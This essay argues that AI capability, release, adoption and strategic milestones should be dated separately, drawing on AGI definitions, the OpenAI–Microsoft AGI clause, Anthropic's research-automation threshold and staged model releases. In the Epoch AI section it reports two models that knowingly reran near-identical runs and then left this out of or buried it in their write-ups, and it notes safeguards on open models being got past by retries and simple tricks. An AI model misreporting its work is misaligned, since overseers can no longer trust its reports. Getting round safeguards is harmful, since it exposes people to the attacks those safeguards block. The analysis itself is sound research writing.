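# Why AI Capability Milestones and Deployment Milestones Should Be Tracked Separately

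## The three kinds of milestone

An AI milestone is a date on which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability, use or influence. Forecasters try to predict these dates, and AI companies and governments tie promises and rules to them. One ability can have several milestones, because researchers may see a system do something new long before most firms use it, and the ability may shift the balance of power between states at a different time.

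Suppose engineers at an AI company see a new model find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack on it, with no human help, in an internal test in January. In April the company opens the model to a few dozen selected security firms, and in September to anyone with an account. A year later a rival publishes an equally able model for anyone to download. Another year passes before half of all large software companies routinely run such a model on their code. At some point, perhaps before the public has heard of the model, a state with access to it might be able to break into other countries' networks faster than they can repair them. Any of these dates could be a correct answer to the question of when AI got this ability.

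The January test marks a *capability milestone*, the first date on which some AI system can do a specified task to a specified standard, regardless of who has access to it. The standard matters because succeeding in one of twenty tries is a different milestone from succeeding in nineteen.

A *deployment milestone* is a date on which people put an ability to use, and there are two kinds. A *release milestone* is the date on which a given group gains access, such as the company's staff, selected partners, the public, or anyone who downloads the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). An *adoption milestone* is the date on which a stated share of people, firms or tasks uses the ability in practice. A developer chooses its release dates and knows them exactly, but nobody chooses adoption dates, so statisticians usually have to estimate them afterwards.

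A *strategic milestone* is the date on which an ability could give a state, company, group or AI system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. A state that could break into many foreign networks could do great damage and still be far from having such a lead.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, draws a similar division. It distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it reaches widely used products; and when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an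 economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Their last stage groups national security with productivity, but there is good reason to separate them, because productivity rises only when many firms use a technology, while a single holder of the technology can gain a lead in power.

It can be unclear which kind of milestone a forecaster means. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that all labour would be fully automated by 2116. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe the labour question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the phrasing, since one question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations.

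### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply economists' terms for the stages between the laboratory and wide use to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that AI will spread slowly. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. A review in Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

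These terms match the milestones only loosely. Invention is about methods, whereas a capability milestone is about tasks, and one method can pass many capability milestones as developers scale it up. Innovation presupposes a product, yet a developer's own staff can use a model for months before any product exists. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. The sequence also has no place for a strategic milestone, because a decisive lead could come without any diffusion.

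### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes a capability, since systems could meet the definition while sitting unused in a laboratory. Testing whether such systems exist would require listing the work people do for pay, weighting it by value, and comparing the systems with human workers on more than half of it. OpenAI provides neither the list nor the weights. If physical work counts, a system without a capable robot body would fail at much of it.

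People can therefore disagree about whether the same model is AGI. Around the end of 2025, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it did not, because it could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She did not think the dispute mattered much, and she tries to avoid the term "AGI".

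One way out is to define AGI as a test score. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2025, adapting tests from human psychometrics that cover ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 27 percent on this scale and GPT-5 reached 57 percent. Anyone with the tests and the model can settle whether it has reached a given score. But the scores are less closely tied to what people worry about or hope for, since a score on a memory test does not show whether a system can hold down a job.

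Cotra instead proposed a milestone that depends on deployment, which she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Systems with all the necessary skills would not qualify if people still built and repaired the power plants. Nobody could run this experiment, so an observer would have to check whether humans were still indispensable at each step of the industrial chain. Cotra acknowledges in Planned Obsolescence that there would probably be an ambiguous period, with a few humans still working and no one sure how much they mattered.

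Cotra chose this target because it bears on a strategic question. AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. But she adds that AI systems might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical tasks, so the strategic milestone could come before the one she proposes to forecast.

### Growth that could happen and growth that has

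*Transformative AI* is the other popular target, and its original definitions already mixed different kinds of milestone. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The simpler one is AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only the transition itself could confirm that AI had met this definition. The more detailed definition lists several ways to qualify. One is for AI systems to be *capable* of the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, which a test of ability and price would be enough to confirm. Another is for some AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to become the main driver of a transition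 on that scale, which again only the transition could confirm. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Cotra put a number on the idea in a 2020 draft report for the same foundation. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI would raise today's growth of 2 to 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent, enough to double the world economy within about four years. But Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. No statistical office could confirm that the milestone had been reached, because an economist would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every profitable use were already in place.

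People tend to drop the condition when they restate the definition. On the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra herself described the measure as software that makes growth go ten times faster. Her colleague Tom Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), summarised her usage as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year. If AI could run most offices at a profit but most firms had not yet adopted it, transformative AI might already exist by Cotra's written definition but not by Davidson's summary.

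*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth precisely. Inflation-adjusted world output in a given year must be more than 30 percent above its highest level in any previous year. This excludes recoveries to earlier levels. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it rebounded to 95, growth would be about 36 percent, but the year would not count because output would still be below its earlier peak. The figures must also come from statistical agencies that measure output at least as well as those of today's rich countries do. This test can identify explosive growth only after it has happened.

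*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, uses a measure that falls between capability and deployment. It is the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could "readily" automate. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes a task needs, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone now doing the work. Davidson estimated that AI able to readily automate 20 percent of tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, if organisations deployed it wherever it was profitable.

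Davidson had considered using growth rates instead. They are easy to measure, he wrote, but AI's abilities might explode while bottlenecks held back or long delayed any effect on output. The share of tasks could reflect those abilities sooner, but he conceded that it would be hard to measure in practice, which leaves any estimate open to dispute.

### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, this problem had commercial consequences under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors. In 2019, Microsoft agreed to commercialise some of what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*,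 OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had arrived until October 2025, so the company that stood to gain from the declaration also decided whether to make it.

In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI. Under the reported test, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The test is formally about capability, but hardly anything short of the profits themselves would prove that a system could generate them, so the date would depend heavily on adoption. Systems could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter for years while customers were slow to buy, and a hugely popular product with narrow abilities might earn the money without being general.

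In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and its cloud service Azure would remain the exclusive host through which other developers reached them. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would also run until verification. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to get there before a declaration. The passages that Willison collects contain no test for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies stated only that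 the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

Two months later they gave up the arrangement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles that dwell less on a future AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The April terms still stand in late 2026. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in its 2026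 fiscal year.

Two companies with good lawyers and every reason to get the definition right ended up using fixed dates. Fixed dates work well enough for payments but less well for safety, because they don't move earlier when AI improves faster than people expected.

### Tying action to a date

Most promises about AI safety concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers and outside testers assess them with *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For the software example, testers might give a model real programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it can exploit. A *safety commitment* is a developer's promise to take some action, such as tightening security or delaying a release, when a stated condition is met.

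OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that tie extra protections to specific dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues explain that these conditions don't depend on AGI because systems well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology. An older commitment in OpenAI's charter does depend on AGI. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical condition for doing so would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so OpenAI would have to act on someone's forecast of a capability milestone.

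The choice of date affects what people are prepared to do. In wargames in 2024, players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capability, but waiting for observed economic effects before setting policy on jobs and education. That advice is sound if dangerous uses can come well before wide adoption, but needlessly burdensome if years of visible adoption always come first. If a strategic milestone can arrive while adoption is still low, a government that waits for adoption figures may act after the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. Deciding which date should prompt action therefore requires evidence of how far apart the dates are and in what order they fall.

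## How a capability is measured and dated

Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from how a model performs on a task. They pick the task, decide what counts as success, set a budget of time, money and attempts, and choose which tools the model may use. They then try to get the model's best work and compare the result with a threshold, the level the ability has to reach. Their choices affect the date recorded for the capability. If the engineers in the software example had allowed one attempt per program instead of fifty, or had withheld a debugging tool, they might have seen no working attack until a better model arrived in the summer.

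### Task, standard and budget

Testers like tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Success on such tasks has prompted speculation that AI will soon automate AI research, but according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the tests cover only narrow, checkable work. In two case studies, researchers gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the paper's authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. A tracker could therefore date the ability to do the engineering for a machine-learning paper to mid-2026 at the latest, but could not yet date the ability to produce the paper itself.

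Another approach is to split research into parts and track each one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings are Epoch's judgement, but repeating them would produce a trend instead of a single date that people could dispute.

Even when everyone agrees on the task, the standard of success can move the date by a year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, traces this figure from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. A 50 percent success rate is low for anyone who wants to hand work over, and at 80 percent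 the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses the 50 percent measure, reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025. AI therefore reached one-hour software tasks in early 2025 by the 50 percent standard and in early 2026 by the 80 percent standard.

To show that AI does a job more cheaply than a person, a tester also needs to know what it costs to have a person do it, and that figure is often missing. METR (2026) observed in July that most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for improving AI training methods report no human result, or only what people managed in 8 or 40 hours. An agent that does better than a person can in a week might still do worse than the same person could in six months.

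A model's score depends on its budget, because models do better with more time to think. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI publishes a curve of scores at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single number. The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If a model succeeds on 20 percent of independent tries, ten tries will include at least one success 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Repeated attempts help someone breaking into computer networks, who needs to get in only once and will know when it has worked. They don't help a firm that wants the model to do its accounts unsupervised, because the firm can't tell which of the ten answers is right.

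### Getting the best out of a model

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, extra software, repeated attempts or further training. Anything the tester misses makes the milestone look later than it was. Anthropic (2026), in the change log for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step in writing, though it thought the error was probably small. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving the elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably made the results more reliable but the dates less precise, since testing every six months can only narrow down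 when a model reached a capability to a six-month period.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when models score close to 100 percent on it. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent later that year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Scores like these can show to within a few months when models passed 50 percent, but they are almost useless for comparing two later models or dating a harder milestone.

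### What happens when the humans leave

Benchmarks measure tasks, but many of the milestones people care about concern whole fields of work. In 2026, Cotra proposed a scale for these in Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to a field's output if all the people stopped working and the machines carried on alone. Until now, output would have fallen to zero in every major sector of the economy. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle without farmers.

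Her scale has three points. Y(H, M) is output with humans and machines both working, Y(0, M) is output with machines alone, and Y(H, 0) is output with humans alone.

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y(0, M) > 0 | Machines can just about produce something unaided |
| Parity | Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0) | Losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Y(0, M) > Y(H, M) | Output would rise if the people left |

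AI has reached supremacy in chess. A human paired with a chess program can match another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

The losses from removing each side need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. For example, a laboratory might make 100 units of progress a year with both, 20 without its AI systems, and 25 without its people. It would have passed parity, but would still lose three quarters of its progress if its people left. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent, a figure she calls arbitrary. She describes this point as somewhat beyond parity. To reach it, the laboratory in the example would have to raise its output without people from 25 units to more than 75, which might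 take some time.

Adequacy, the point at which AI systems can barely do AI research without people, may pass without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks that today's agents, left alone to do this research, would get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks, but she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of them writing bad code might push the field forward a little over years. To test this, a company would have to send its researchers home and wait, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. Nobody hands over work when machines can barely do it, because people are still far better at that point. Evidence of parity with human researchers should be easier to get, since companies will have commercial reasons to hand over larger and larger pieces of work.

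Cotra's best guess is that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, if it has not already, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the same three milestones in AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants, to follow as robots spread.

She also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast among people who expect powerful AI within a few years. The effect was larger still in the 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, where asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median date from 2047 to 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and consistent answers would have put the two dates close together. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives 2047 as the date for "every job",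 which is closer to the question about occupations.

The survey is best read as a record of what researchers expected in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a specific purpose) without human help. In 2026, agents were already running training experiments of this sort on their own.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

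The automation of AI research is hard to date, and it matters more than most milestones because AI systems that improve AI could bring forward every later one. Anthropic attaches safety commitments to a threshold for this automation. In 2025, its policy distinguished between AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and AI that could dramatically speed up progress. The February 2026 version described that acceleration as two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happening in one year.

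Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's overall abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall abilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows arithmetically that the choice between these meanings makes a great difference.

AI capabilities improve partly because companies train models on more computing power and partly because researchers find methods that use computing power more efficiently. If each source adds one unit of progress a year, doubling the total without faster growth in computing power would require three units from better methods, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. If methods already supplied two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to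 three times.

Better methods depend on computing power as well as researchers' labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is fast. Cotra therefore puts the labour speed-up needed by late 2026 at perhaps ten times, though she calls this very uncertain.

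Under the looser reading, Anthropic might have reached the threshold as early as February 2026. In a survey that month, the median staff member estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Under the reading Anthropic adopted in April, the gain would have needed to be several times as large.

### The February argument

That survey came from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the work. Anthropic's own tests did not clearly support this. Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one set, which involved improving machine-learning code and training small models. It scored 0.613 on another set, built partly from scaled-down versions of past Anthropic research projects. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher for any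 model scoring below 0.6, a threshold based on the test designer's judgement. Opus 4.6 also solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software problems. Anthropic's best estimate was that the pace of progress had stayed fairly steady over the past year, but it had low confidence in this.

So much of the argument depended on the survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether it was more than 50 percent likely that three months of work on the software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the company, none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, which suggests that people find this hard to judge.

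METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6 percent of the sample of 16, as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct this. METR's more basic objection was that the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could replace the researchers.

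METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The lack of reports is fair evidence that no disaster was under way, but weaker evidence about what the model could do, because a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

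### Epoch AI's experiment

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried to observe directly what a model could do, instead of asking people to imagine it in a survey. Epoch asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique of the same general kind as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared their improvements with SDPO's.

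Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Neither model reported this accurately. Both had rerun nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this problem and went ahead. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also presented old ideas as new. Anyone who trusted the write-ups could have dated the milestone to October 2026.

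By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and it searched its starting code for the technique's name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after disappointing results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so the models struggled to carry out an idea even when they didn't have to come up with it. This kind of test also stops being useful quickly, because a model that has already learned the answer can't show that it could have found it independently.

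Epoch describes these as early results, and the sample is small, with only two models and one technique. Still, 15 percent is far below 100, so the experiment is good evidence that neither model could reliably do a whole research project of this kind on that budget.

### Twice as fast, or nearly

Models that fail Epoch's test can still speed up a company's research a great deal. By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to a news story on Webull about Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic believed AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

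One newer test was not yet saturated. Anthropic measured how often a model could find the root cause of technical problems its staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. The best model, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8 percent. The company thinks 85 percent would mark a full substitute for its research staff. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report, Mowshowitz calls 62.8 percent "remarkably high". He also relays that Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning of a runaway process, in which AI research feeds on itself and delivers at least a thousandfold effective increase in computing power within a year.

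Cotra explains that, under the policy in force since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

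Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw everything found that much of the removed material could plausibly be read in several ways. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

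### A date with two ends

Anthropic, METR and Cotra all had some reason for their answers, and any single date would hide their disagreement. A better record would give an interval that begins on the first day the evidence could no longer rule the ability out and ends when someone demonstrates it. On METR's reading, the interval for the doubling of research speed had begun by 15 July 2026, the last day the August report covered. It had not ended as of November, because a range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below 2.

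The intervals for other milestones vary widely. When a task is short and a computer can check the answer, the interval may last only weeks. The interval for replacing an entry-level researcher had opened by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 passed the score meant to rule out that capability. The interval for Epoch's milestone, inventing a training method as good as SDPO, had not opened for either of the two models Epoch tested in October. Cotra's doubts suggest that the interval for adequacy in AI research may already have opened, and it might never close with a clear demonstration.

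Poor elicitation can make an ability look ruled out when it isn't, so the interval opens too late. Confidential evidence can keep the interval open after insiders already know the answer, and inflated write-ups like those of Sol and Fable 5 could close it too soon. Better access for outsiders would probably narrow it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and letting independent evaluators check the figures from inside the company.

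## From first internal use to open release

Access to a new ability widens in steps, from the developer's own staff to anyone who downloads an equally able model. At each step, more people could use the ability to do harm. But the developer can withdraw access at any point until someone publishes the weights, after which nobody can withdraw it.

### Who can do harm, and what the developer can undo

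A *training checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training. Few people can run it, but any of them could misuse it, and a thief who copied it would have the model permanently. The developer can stop training at any time, but someone could still steal the saved weights. Deleting them helps only if nobody has already taken a copy.

*Internal deployment* is use of the model inside the company that built it. Any employee with access could now use it to do harm, and the model itself could do harm while working as an agent on the company's code and servers. The company can switch the model off quickly but may struggle to undo what it has already done. If the model has written bad code or training data for the next model, the company has to find the damage before it can repair it.

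Selected partners normally send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. A partner's employee, or someone who broke into a partner's account, could abuse the model. But the developer knows who its partners are, can limit their uses by contract, and can cut one off without affecting the others.

After general release, anyone with an account can try to get round the safeguards, such as filters that catch dangerous requests. The developer can ban users, improve the filters or withdraw the model entirely. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. According to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes, a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals arrived that afternoon. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic disabled both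 models for every customer the same day. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, explains that the company could not check nationality in real time and restored the models about three weeks later, after the government lifted the order. Even after a withdrawal, customers keep any attack code the model wrote for them, and rivals keep any answers they saved to train their own models.

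The last step is publishing the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply tried again a few times.

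Money and hardware still limit who can use an open model, though not by much. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models they resembled. In August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics chips trailed the best AI by a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings.

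### Mythos Preview, from February to September

Anthropic has published the dates of the early steps in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that first made this sequence a public issue. During training, the company saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Worried about damage to its internal systems, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model would behave safely before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives 24 February as the first day of internal use.

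In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, without human help, wrote *exploits*, which are working attacks that use those flaws. On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. A limited set of partners that maintain important software got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

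A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and found the risk of catastrophe low in each case. Anthropic held the model back because of its hacking ability, which that assessment did not cover.

The Risk Report that Anthropic published on 24 February, the day staff got the model, did not cover it either. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report to include an unreleased model only when the company determines that it could add significant risk beyond its public models, and Anthropic may not have reached that view by then. Even so, for six weeks the public had a risk assessment of a model that was no longer the company's most capable.

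Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began and 63 days after the partners got access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 automatically sends certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would also redirect some legitimate work at first.

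June 9 was therefore a release milestone for ordinary programming and office work, and only partly for hacking. The public could use a model capable of writing advanced exploits, but its safeguards were meant to block that use. A record of a release date has to include both the ability released and the group that gained access to it.

For hacking, the equivalent date came with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Z.ai gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It later published the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent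 of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model that month. Roughly seven months had passed since Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, and five since its partners did.

Open models were closing the gap, so restricting the model in the meantime may have been pointless unless defenders used the time well. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already caught up, but the best open model that AISI tested around then was still a few months behind, performing like closed models from between November and February. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according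 to Fasano and colleagues. A flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. In an October experiment on Epoch's list of findings, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Some models stay at the second step for longer. In August, Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, Model 1 and the more capable Model 2, but announced no plan to release either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff "heavily used" Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been. The public learned of Model 2 only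 because Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months.

### How far behind the open models are

Outsiders usually can't see the internal dates, so they measure only the *open-weight lag*, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

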